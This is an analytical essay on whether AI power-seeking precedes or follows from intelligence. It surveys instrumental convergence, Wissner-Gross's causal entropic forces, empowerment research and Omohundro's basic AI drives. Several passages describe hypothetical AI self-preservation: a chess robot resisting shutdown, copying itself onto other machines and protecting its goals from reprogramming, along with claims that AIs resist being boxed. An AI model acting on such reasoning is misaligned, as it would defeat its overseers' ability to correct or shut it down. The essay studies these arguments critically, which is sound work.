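# Does Power-Seeking Come Before Intelligence or Follow From It?

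## What the question asks

Power-seeking, in the study of artificial intelligence, is behaviour that gains or keeps the ability to bring about many different outcomes. It matters because of a well-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives roughly this version. Power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI agents will tend to pursue it. Developers will find it hard to be sure, before they release such an agent, that they have trained the tendency out. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power may well get it, at humanity's expense. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

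In this story, a machine first becomes intelligent, then uses that intelligence to work out that control over its surroundings would be useful, and so seeks it. Science fiction has followed the same order for decades, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to the *Terminator* films.

In 2013 the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross suggested that the effort to take control comes first and intelligence emerges from it. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) had just proposed a link between intelligence and a physical tendency to keep many futures open. "We may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong," he said in an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) described his account as the exact opposite of the science-fiction plot, in which intelligence comes first.

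An intelligent machine could come to seek control, or a machine that seeks control could become intelligent by doing so. These are hard to tell apart from the outside. Wissner-Gross pointed out to io9 that good chess players try to preserve their freedom of action. A strong player may have worked out that open options win games, or the habit of keeping options open may have made her strong, and an observer would see the same moves either way.

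### The terms

Intelligence is the most troublesome word here, because some definitions would settle the question in advance. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, for example, defined intelligence as the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", which already ties it to getting ahead. Legg and Hutter's own definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and researchers still use it as a reference point, as in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They included goals deliberately, having argued in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that an agent with no objective would show no observable sign of its intelligence.

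A definition that assumes less leaves more of the question open. Legg and Hutter's collection includes the psychologist W. V. Bingham's definition of intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. A woman shows plenty of it if she moves to a foreign city and within a month has found a flat, understood the buses and repaired a type of boiler she had never seen. A pocket calculator lacks it because it can only do arithmetic, even though it beats her at long division. Solving a problem still requires some standard of success, but the standard can be somebody else's. For example, an accountant can do a client's books brilliantly without caring how rich the client gets.

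Goal pursuit means choosing actions because of their expected outcomes. A man who walks to the bakery for bread is pursuing a goal, and one sign of this is that he will walk somewhere else if the bakery moves. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this sign to define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a flow of water is not an agent by this definition, even if it produces the result somebody wanted, because it would sit in the same spot if sitting there let the water through. The distinction matters for power because a system can end up with many options by luck, without having acted in order to get them.

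A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For someone going on holiday, the holiday might be the final goal and the plane ticket an instrumental one. The traveller buys the ticket because they expect it to get them there, and needs no separate urge to buy tickets. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopaedia article, illustrates the confusion of the two with a joke argument that everyone on a plane must enjoy buying tickets, since nobody gets on without one.

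A drive is a standing tendency to act towards some end, whatever the source of the tendency. Hunger is built in, checking the front door every night is learned, and a rule of saving a tenth of each month's pay may come from reasoning. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote two early papers on the subject, used "drive" for tendencies that any advanced AI would have unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word implies an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He noted that people file their tax returns because trouble follows if they don't, and nobody would normally say they have a drive to file. The objection is fair for the everyday meaning, but filing every year does count as a drive in the broad sense. This broad use is harmless as long as readers remember that it leaves open where the tendency came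 from.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whichever outcome the agent wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) illustrates it with money, which is useful for many goals, and with a physically restrained person, who can achieve very few. Survival and resources both contribute to power. Tarsney points out that staying alive is useful because an agent must be alive to have any power to pursue its goals. Power-seeking, also called control-seeking, is behaviour that gains or keeps power, and it doesn't require malice. A teenager who takes mathematics because it keeps more university courses open is seeking power in this sense.

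Bostrom's paper also gives the usual statement of two claims that much of the debate relies on. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, the sand-counting machine and a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi both have a reason to stay switched on.

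The two claims are compatible, since final goals can differ widely while the means to them overlap. But instrumental convergence is still disputed. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of it establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Tarsney finds at least some truth in it, but thinks this may be of limited use for predicting what a particular agent will do.

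### Three meanings of "before"

Even with the terms fixed, "which comes first?" is ambiguous, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another without noticing.

"First" can be about explanation, meaning which of the two produces the other. A rough test is to ask whether intelligence would still have arisen if nothing had ever tried to gain control of anything, and whether anything would still seek control if nothing could plan. Wissner-Gross's phrase "order of dependence" refers to this explanatory sense.

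The question can also be about time, meaning whether power-seeking or intelligence appeared earlier in the evolution of a species or the training of an AI model. Order in time is the easiest of the three to observe, at least in principle, but it is weak evidence that the earlier trait explains the later one. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, but doesn't cause it. The change in air pressure moves the needle and also helps cause the storm.

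Power-seeking can also be a matter of motivation. An agent might want power only because it helps with something else, or it might want power as a final goal, which is intrinsic power-seeking.

Money shows how much the answers can differ. Mill remarked in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it will buy. Yet some come to want to have it more than to spend it, and their desire to have it keeps growing while the desires it once served fade.

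The psychologist Gordon Allport built a general theory on cases like this. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them. He mentions a miser who perhaps learned thrift when he was desperately poor, and whose hoarding grows stronger every year, long after the poverty has ended. Allport calls any remaining link between the new motive and the old one "historical, not functional".

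The three questions don't all have the same answer for the miser. In time, his need for food and rent came before his love of money. The need also comes first in explanation, because it made him thrifty and his thrift turned into love of money. In motivation the order is reversed, because he now wants money for its own sake and will skip meals to keep it. A visitor who looked only at what he wants today would call his love of money basic, while his biographer would call it derived. Both would be right, because they would be answering different questions.

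(Whether a particular miser really does want money for itself is harder to establish than an anecdote can show. He may still be hoarding against some disaster he expects. A better test would be to guarantee him, for life, everything that money could buy, and then see whether he goes on hoarding.)

Information is useful for a huge range of goals, and a pure planner would collect it only when it expected the information to help. According to Arbital's article, natural selection gave humans curiosity, a separate drive to find things out. A toddler who empties a kitchen cupboard has not reasoned that knowing what is inside will be useful later. Unlike the miser, who earlier in his life wanted money as a means to other things, the toddler never wanted information as a means. The usefulness of information explains the toddler's curiosity only through the evolution of the species.

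Mill thought people come to love power in much the same way as money, except that he saw some immediate pleasure in power that at least looks natural, and none in money. He still believed that power attracts people most because it helps them enormously in getting everything else they wish for. So even in humans, the love of power may have two sources, an inborn liking and a habit that began with usefulness, and the same person could easily have both.

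### Four views

Wissner-Gross holds the control-first view, that control-seeking is more basic than intelligence and produces it. Omohundro and Bostrom gave the intelligence-first view its standard form. On this view, control-seeking results when a capable planner reasons about its goals and finds that power would help.

Defenders of the common-root view think intelligence and control-seeking grow together from the same causes. The LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) traces both to the many subtasks that real-world problems share. On the separability view, evolution linked intelligence with control-seeking in living creatures, but machines can be intelligent without seeking control. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defended this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American,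 2019). They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate.

These views conflict less than their labels suggest, because their defenders are often answering different questions. LeCun and Zador's argument is about where the survival instinct came from. Someone could accept it and still agree with Bostrom, since a machine built to count sand might have no survival instinct and still work out that it can't count while it is switched off. To rebut Bostrom, LeCun and Zador would also need to argue that a capable machine won't reason its way to seeking power, or that its designers can easily stop it. The control-first and intelligence-first views do disagree directly about whether power-seeking explains intelligence or the reverse, though each could be right about different systems.

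### The four-ending example

A small decision problem makes these disagreements easier to handle. An agent at a place called Start can move to Off, where it can do nothing more, or to Hub, from which it can reach X, Y or Z.

```
Start --> Off
Start --> Hub --> X, Y or Z
```

Once the agent reaches Off, X, Y or Z, it stays there, so the problem has four possible endings. Hub is a place on the way to X, Y and Z. Turner and colleagues work with similar small problems and use "terminal state" for a place that no action leads out of. The agent is like a delivery robot starting its last shift. It can roll into a cupboard, where a technician switches it off for good, or to a junction with three rooms, each with a door that locks behind it.

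We haven't yet specified what the agent wants. It might want X, or it might want Off, in which case it should go straight there and Hub is of no use to it. The layout determines only what the agent can reach. Three of the four endings lie beyond Hub, so moving to Hub is power-seeking in the same mild sense as the teenager's choice of mathematics. A commenter on tailcalled's post, jacob_cannell, prefers the term "optionality-seeking", arguing that "power-seeking" sounds sinister and that people do it innocently all the time, for example when they make friends.

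The example also shows why motivation is so hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose one agent wants X, and another cares nothing for X, Y or Z but likes having several options. Both go from Start to Hub, so an observer can't tell them apart until they get there. The difference can show only at Hub, where the agent that wants X loses nothing by going on to X, but the agent that likes having options gives them up as soon as it takes another step.

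## Intelligence as a product of seeking control

An agent that goes to Hub only because it likes having options closely resembles the systems in *Causal Entropic Forces*. Wissner-Gross and Freer pushed simple simulated objects towards states from which more futures were possible, without giving them a task, and the objects' behavior looked clever. Whether Wissner-Gross was right to put control-seeking before intelligence depends a good deal on what the push consists of and what it needs to work.

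### How the push works

Physicists already had the idea of an entropic force. In a stretched rubber band, for example, the long molecules can lie in only a few arrangements. When the band is released, random jostling crumples them, because there are vastly more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. The stretched band pulls on your fingers even though nothing draws the molecules towards a particular shape. The strength of the pull is the temperature times the rate at which the entropy (roughly, the logarithm of the number of arrangements) rises as the band shortens.

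Wissner-Gross and Freer count the paths a system could take between now and some later time, instead of the arrangements it could be in now.

The calculation starts with every path the system could follow from its present state within a time horizon, τ, of perhaps ten seconds. Without randomness there would be only one path, so the simulations add random kicks like those that heat gives to small particles.

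The next step is to measure how varied those paths are:

```
S_c = −k_B × (sum over all paths of Pr(path) × ln Pr(path))
```

S_c is the causal path entropy, Pr(path) is the probability that the system takes a particular path given where it is now, and k_B is a constant that sets the units. The paper uses an integral here because its paths are continuous. If there are N equally likely paths, the causal path entropy equals k_B ln N. In the four-ending example, with a horizon of one step and a random choice of door, Hub has three paths and a causal path entropy of k_B ln 3, or about 1.1 k_B. Off has only one path, staying put, so its causal path entropy is zero.

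Finally, a force pushes the system in the direction in which S_c rises fastest:

```
F = T_c ∇S_c
```

The symbol ∇ stands for the steepest upward slope, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the push. The four-ending example has separate places rather than slopes, so the nearest equivalent is to step to whichever neighbouring place has the higher S_c, which takes the agent from Start to Hub.

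For a moving object, this works out as an average of small nudges. If a toy car can roll slightly left or slightly right, the software tries many random nudges, follows each one to the horizon, and pushes the car towards the nudges that opened up more varied futures. The variety covers everything in the system, so a nudge that would send a nearby ball rolling off in all sorts of directions scores well even if the car itself stops.

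The force disappears if all places are exactly alike, because none then has more possible futures than the others. It also disappears when the time horizon is zero, or when the system and its surroundings are completely predictable.

### Four simulations

The simplest simulation was of a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed the particle to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion could take it along the widest variety of paths.

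Wissner-Gross and Freer then tried a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole hung down at first, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced there. An upright pole scores well because it is unstable, so the cart can swing it to any other angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but it would always turn the same way, which limits its possible motions.

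The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. One small disc sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lies outside. The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then bump into the freed disc directly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as a sort of play.

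The cooperation puzzle has two large discs in separate compartments, each with a handle. A string joins the handles and runs round a bar that holds a third disc out of reach. Pulling both ends at once brings the bar down far more effectively than pulling one. The two large discs start at different distances from their handles, so they have to coordinate their timing. A separate force drove each disc, yet they lined up, pushed down together and brought the third disc within reach.

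Interesting behaviour appeared in all four simulations when the push was strong enough and the horizon was long enough. For the pole, the push had to outweigh the energy needed to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle. Only the horizon condition matters for the control-first view, because looking far enough ahead is already a kind of foresight.

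### Takeover and confinement

The paper is fairly cautious and offers a "first step" towards a physical link between intelligence and entropy. In a public talk, Wissner-Gross went much further. He called the equation the closest thing he had seen to an E = mc² for intelligence and said that general intelligence may emerge directly from "control grabbing".

Wissner-Gross drew a prediction from this about what researchers call "boxing" an AI, which means shutting it off from the outside world so that it can't do any damage. He told io9 that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", and suggested redefining artificial general intelligence as the physical result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. His example was an earlier balancing experiment in which an agent on a pogo stick broke the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular rhythm. He compared this to an AI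 trying to escape.

If intelligence is defined as a process that keeps its future options open, the prediction that it resists confinement follows from the definition and is weaker than it sounds. It would be more interesting to learn that systems resist confinement when they count as intelligent for some other reason, such as their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A translator confined to a room may do excellent work all week without trying to leave, and nobody would think her less intelligent for it.

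The pogo stick example doesn't add much. The agent found a sequence of moves that the simulator handled badly, and a program that maximises almost any score will exploit a bug like this if doing so raises the score. The same kind of force acted on the particle in the box, which settled in the middle.

Wissner-Gross told io9 that he had no universal answer to whether such an AI would be friendly. He pointed to automated trading systems, which compete for scarce resources and have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy. But he also cited his own cooperation puzzle, where working together opened up more possible futures than working apart. So even on his theory, whether control-seeking leads to conflict depends on the situation.

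Wissner-Gross also tried to derive goals from control-seeking. In his talk he compared pursuing a goal to passing through a tunnel to reach many places on the far side, or tying up money now to be richer later. This explains why someone would pursue a goal that leads to more options, but not why a man would spend his savings looking after his dying father, or why a novelist would settle on one ending and give up the others. In the four-ending example, it explains why an agent would go to Hub, but not why it would prefer X to Y once there.

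He told Inside Science that the software, Entropica, "self-determines what its own objective is". This is misleading, because Wissner-Gross and Freer gave it an objective from the beginning, which was to keep as many paths open as possible. They did not give it a separate objective for each task. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, argued that any program that maximises some quantity in a simulated situation has the potential to solve some problems. The commenter thought much of the intelligence lies in choosing a quantity that will bring about the result you want.

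The same commenter complained that Wissner-Gross had labelled the discs as a hand, a tool and a piece of food only after seeing where they ended up. This is a little unfair, since he and Freer built the puzzle to resemble a test for chimpanzees and crows. But the complaint is partly right, because a crow that pokes a stick into a tube wants the food, whereas in the simulation the trapped disc had no more value than any other object the large disc could move.

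### Where the foresight came from

The software calculates each push by simulating what would happen next, using built-in laws of motion for discs, strings and poles. A crow looking at food in a tube has no such simulator, so it has to work out from experience that a stick can move the food. Experimenters use the test largely to find out whether it can.

A woman repairing an unfamiliar boiler in her new city shows her intelligence mostly in working out what the valves do. She would need much less intelligence if she had a perfect simulator of the boiler and could try every possible repair in it. Entropica had this kind of simulator for its own environment, so it had much less to work out.

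Wissner-Gross and Freer more or less acknowledge the need for this, writing that real agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from "learned models of their world". But learning a good model of an unfamiliar world is one of the hardest parts of general intelligence, and the force doesn't explain how any agent does it. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) raised a similar problem for biology, since living things generally don't get the glimpse of the future that the simulated discs get. Four years after the paper, Wissner-Gross told the magazine he was still working on "a practical, biologically plausible, mechanism" for the forces.

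A defender of the control-first view could reply that wanting control gives an agent a good reason to learn how the world works. That seems right. A child who loves making things happen will press every button in the lift and find out what each one does. Her love of control explains why she uses her ability to learn, but she must already have that ability. Wissner-Gross himself told io9 that natural selection in fast-changing environments should eventually produce organisms that adapt by modelling their surroundings. On that account, natural selection produces the ability to model, and the organism's pursuit of control is at best one reason why the ability is useful.

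So the simulations support a narrower claim than the one about takeover. If a system can already predict its world, a general preference for keeping its future options open can be enough to produce several kinds of useful behaviour, without a separate goal for each. That is still surprising, but it doesn't show that intelligence emerges from control-seeking, because the ability to predict came first.

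### An objection to the mathematics

There may also be a problem with the force itself. In *Comment*, a short response to the paper, Kappen (2013) argues that the force should be zero in the published examples.

Kappen points out that when a system's next state depends only on its present state, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. Each step's entropy depends only on the spread of the random kicks. If that spread is the same everywhere, the path's entropy is the same from every starting point, so it has no slope and there is no force.

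Whether a particle in a corner has fewer possible paths than one in the middle depends on what happens when a path hits a wall. For example, a toy robot that moves one square left or right at random in a corridor of five squares has four possible two-move paths from the middle square. If paths that hit a wall are not counted, it has only two from an end square, so the middle has more open futures. But if the robot stays where it is for any move that would hit a wall, every square has four equally likely paths, and the middle has no advantage.

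Kappen says the paper's examples all have elastic walls, which bounce objects back. A bounce only gives a mirror image of the path the object would have taken, so he thinks the walls make no difference to the entropy. Making the time steps shorter and shorter doesn't help, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. Path entropy measured relative to some reference motion does vary from place to place, but the paper doesn't specify a reference.

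He allows one possible exception. The argument no longer holds if the calculation leaves out some of the moving parts. This may explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but it wouldn't explain the particle or the pole.

If Kappen is right, the paper's equation can't account for half of its own results, which is a serious fault. His objection does less damage to the broader idea, because it assumes equal randomness everywhere, and in many situations some places offer more options than others. For example, Hub has three exits and Off has none, however one treats the walls.

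Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, mainly claims priority, having published similar equations about ten years earlier for a simple model of particles that form an elastic body. He also calls the claim about path diversity "only partially true", but he supports this with an alternative formalism, not a case where the claim fails.

Other researchers used the principle without treating it as a drive. *Causal Entropic Forces* describes a force on a particle, but *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance. If we know nothing about which future path an animal will take, we should give every available path equal probability, which makes the animal more likely to turn in a direction where more paths begin. On this reading, nothing in the animal seeks control. Someone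 watching a crowd leave a stadium might likewise expect more people to take the road with more turnings, because more routes home begin there.

### Made-up physics

The best-known criticism came from the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis in the *New Yorker*. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), one of their objections was that the physics is "made up". Real particles don't obviously look ahead and choose paths that keep their options open.

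Ball, a science writer, defended the paper on this point. Physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, and he thought the paper's rule was reasonable to explore. Davis replied that physicists may enjoy a simple equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, but he and Marcus look for theories with explanatory or computational power and care very little whether they are simple.

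Both have a point, but Davis's matters more here. An invented rule can show that some behaviour is possible under that rule, but to explain why crows and people are intelligent, it would have to describe something that really happens in them.

Ball became more sceptical after watching Entropica's promotional video, which claimed that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. He asked whether it had really made money or had only done well in a simple simulation. According to the narration in Wissner-Gross's talk, the stock was simulated and its price moved within a range. Buying low and selling high works well under those conditions, but real share prices don't reliably stay within a range.

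### Empowerment

The idea of an agent that keeps its options open was not new in 2013. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter from a research group that works with the computer scientist Daniel Polani called the concept "essentially identical" to empowerment, which Polani and others had studied for years. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actions, through the world, to its own later senses. They had introduced the measure in 2005. In slightly simplified notation, from *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, it is:

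```
Empowerment = max I(A ; S)
```

A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, and S is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much you would learn about S by finding out A. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

At Hub, the delivery robot can choose between three doors, each leading to a different room. If it picks each door with probability 1/3, an observer starts with log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which room it will end up in. Learning which door it picked removes all of that uncertainty. No other set of probabilities removes more uncertainty, so the one-step empowerment of Hub is about 1.58 bits.

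| Where the robot is | What can happen in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Off | It stays there | 0 bits |
| Start | It goes to Off or Hub | 1 bit |
| Hub | It goes to the room it chooses, X, Y or Z | about 1.58 bits |
| Hub with faulty doors | It ends up in X, Y or Z at random, whatever it chooses | 0 bits |

A robot at Start that moves to the neighbouring place with the higher empowerment will go to Hub. The row with the faulty doors shows how empowerment differs from causal path entropy. Three futures are still possible and equally likely, so the path entropy is as high as before, but the robot cannot influence which one happens, so its empowerment is zero. Power, in the sense of the ability to bring about outcomes, is therefore much closer to empowerment than to path entropy, though Turner and colleagues measure it differently, by averaging over many possible goals.

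Klyubin and colleagues point out that many things living creatures value also give them options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They suggest that a general tendency towards empowerment might guide a creature wherever evolution hasn't yet supplied a more specific drive, and that the useful parts of this tendency might later "crystallize" into specific drives. They present this control-first view of motivation as a hypothesis.

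They tested empowerment on their own cart and pole. The controller could push the cart left or right, and it measured empowerment by working through all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and counting how many different pole angles they could lead to. If the pole leant too far, no sequence could stop it from falling, and the controller's empowerment dropped to zero. At each moment the controller chose the push that led to more empowerment. This kept the pole upright, although they had not given the controller the goal of balancing it.

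But Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent the equations of motion, so it could again predict perfectly. They also chose to have it sense the angle of the pole, which is a fairly strong hint about which part of the world matters. The number of steps also limits its foresight, since nothing beyond that horizon is counted.

Two of their other experiments support the control-first view better, because they deal with how an agent gets information. In one, an evolutionary algorithm designed sensors for a simulated agent near a signal source. The algorithm scored each sensor almost entirely by the empowerment it gave the agent, with a small penalty for complexity. Near the source, it produced compact clusters of detectors that gave the agent its approximate position. From about 12 squares away, it produced thin arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Selecting for control therefore did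 produce better ways of sensing, and different ones for different surroundings, but an algorithm outside the agent did the selecting.

The other experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog. It tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, while the experimenters occasionally put a book there. The effect of a tilt on the distance reading depends on whether the book is there, so an agent that knows about the book has more empowerment than one that doesn't. An agent that built up its memory in whatever way most increased its empowerment would therefore have a reason to keep track of the book. This is the paper's best argument that seeking control can lead to understanding. But the agent would still need some way to build and compare memories, which wanting control doesn't provide.

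### Agents that seek variety

An agent that only maximises empowerment can end up doing very little. Once it finds a place with many options, using one may mean giving up the others. If the robot could wait at Hub, it would stay there for ever, like someone who never spends a gift card because it could still buy anything in the shop.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose a "maximum occupancy principle". Under this principle, an agent aims to keep doing varied things and visiting varied states, and food matters only because it lets the agent keep moving. Most theories say the reverse, that animals explore because it helps them find rewards.

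In each situation, the agent earns credit for how unpredictable its own action is, and possibly also for how unpredictable the result is. It maximises the expected total:

```
sum over time of  γ^t × [ α H(action) + β H(next state) ]
```

H is entropy, and the weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes the distant future count slightly less. A dead agent can only stay where it is, which earns no reward, so these agents generally avoid dying without anyone having to add a survival instinct.

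The four-ending example shows how this differs from empowerment. Suppose only the variety of actions counts and γ is very close to 1. At Hub, the agent chooses X, Y and Z equally often. At Start, it goes to Hub about three times in four and to Off about one time in four, because that makes all four endings equally likely. The empowerment agent would never go to Off. If there were thousands of further moves beyond Hub, the variety-seeking agent would almost never go to Off either, because it would give up so much variety by doing so.

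Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The variety-seeking agent stocked up on food and travelled through all four rooms, and when its energy ran low it went straight to food. An agent that maximised food spent most of its time near one source. An agent that moved at random died before it had explored much.

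In another test, a simulated mouse had to get food while a cat chased it. The mouse often teased the cat, led it round an obstacle and reached the food while the cat was away from it. It circled the obstacle clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse that maximised its time alive did much the same, but went clockwise about 90 percent of the time. Someone who watched only the first mouse might easily think it was playing.

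*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests why agents like this seem to have goals. An agent that wanted as much variety as possible at every step would just move at random. One that also cares about variety much later sometimes has to act predictably now, such as by walking directly to the food. The question is still open, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares the principle with rival theories partly on whether goal-directed action emerges without anyone encoding it.

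In the grid, the designers again supplied a great deal. They gave the agents an exact model of what each action would do, and the mouse always knew where the cat was. They also made energy run down and food restore it, and the agent's trips to the food depend on these rules.

A simulated four-legged robot is better evidence, because it had to learn how to move by trial and error. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it a preference for variety but no reward for walking. The only conditions they imposed were that the episode ended if its body touched the ground or rose too high. The preference for variety led it to learn to steady itself and walk around, which nobody had programmed it to do, and sometimes it jumped or spun. When food was added and its energy was running down, it went directly to the food.

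They also trained a robot whose only reward was for staying alive. It too learned to stay up, and they adjusted the randomness in its behaviour so that both robots survived for about the same time. But it travelled much less and spent long periods hardly moving. The preference for variety therefore wasn't needed for learning, but it affected what the robot learned to do, giving it a wider range of skills. This is some support for the control-first view, because a wide range of skills is part of general intelligence.

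It's also doubtful that variety-seeking should count as control-seeking. One version of the grid had a "noisy" room where the agent was moved at random. Agents that gave weight to unpredictable results could find this room attractive, although they had no control there. In another test, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. When unpredictable results counted as much as unpredictable actions, the agent left the fence open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. An agent that wanted control would have much less reason to let the pet out.

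### Land's version

The philosopher Nick Land arrived at something like the control-first view without any simulations. His 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality* rejects the orthogonality thesis. Omohundro expected any advanced AI to have drives to protect itself, acquire resources and become more capable, and Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. In his view, every final goal in nature began as a means to something else and then outgrew it, as the miser's love of money did. But even if Land is right about where goals come from, it doesn't follow that they are all still forms of control-seeking. A mother's love for her baby may exist because it helped her ancestors' genes to survive, but she can still give up her sleep, her savings and most of her freedom without thinking about what the baby will later enable her to do.

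## Power as a means that intelligent planners discover

Land took Omohundro's drives to be the only real purposes, but Omohundro derived them from another purpose that sounds harmless. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

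Nobody would have given the robot these aims. On the intelligence-first view, it would work them out for itself. It has a final goal, chess, and a model of the world that lets it predict what its actions will lead to. The model shows that it is more likely to succeed if it survives, has more resources and keeps the same goal. It then acts on this whenever the gain is greater than the cost:

```
[P(success with the extra power) − P(success without it)] × V > C
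```

P means probability, V is how much success is worth to the agent, and C is what the agent gives up to get the extra power, in the same units as V. If a second computer would raise a robot's chance of winning a tournament from 60 to 61 percent, the robot should get one if it costs less than a hundredth of what winning is worth.

The reasoning is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He thought this desire didn't always come from greed, because even a man who would be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping what he has unless he gets more.

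### The chess robot's drives

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. The robot has a reason to study how it works and rewrite its own code, because better algorithms would help it win more games. It also has a reason to make its goal precise. "Play good chess" doesn't specify whether one brilliant win is better than three dull ones, and a robot that keeps switching between the two will waste effort. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and to choose, at least roughly, the actions with the highest expected score.

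Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to protect that function. If its owner reprogrammed it to play draughts as well, it would play less chess, which would be a loss under its current utility function. The robot also has a reason to protect the part of itself that counts wins, since a faulty counter could leave it satisfied without playing any chess.

Self-protection is the simplest case. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot plays no chess while it is off, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. In his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot gives a very low score to a future in which someone has unplugged it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing that future. This weakens the reassurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine.

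The last drives are to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. More computing power lets the robot analyse more positions, and a copy on another machine can keep playing if somebody unplugs the original.

The argument is stronger for some of these drives than for others. A chess robot can't play when it is switched off, but the pressure towards a tidy utility function depends on the agent's circumstances. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker can offer this agent a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee that it loses money. But an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, has little reason to put effort into correcting its beliefs.

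### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom turned the drives into a more careful claim. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five of these things and gave exceptions to most.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not help |
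|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can do the work |
| Unchanged final goals | The agent's future self will pursue what it wants now | Others would reward a change, or the agent wants to become different |
| Better thinking and more information | The agent makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or learning costs too much |
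| Better technology | The same materials produce more | The agent has no use for it, or it could become a threat |
| More resources | The agent can build or compute more | The agent can't make use of them, or rivals already have them |

Some of the exceptions would matter in practice. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let other agents check that it has done so, because they may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent with no further use for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

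His case for acquiring resources goes further than Hobbes's because it doesn't depend on having rivals. An AI that cared only about one small region of space and faced no opposition could still use material from elsewhere to build stronger defences around the region, or to build computers that work out better uses for it. Whether this was worthwhile would depend on how much effort and material it took. An AI with probes that could copy themselves could colonise much of the universe after a single launch, but an agent without such technology might reasonably decide not to expand.

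The second part of Bostrom's claim needs more support than the first part gives it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the step between them requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An action can raise the chance of success and still be a poor choice. Learning Latin may improve a student's chance of passing a French exam, but if the exam is on Friday, she should be learning French verbs. Likewise, an AI might judge that more power would help it reach its goal but that some other action would be a better choice.

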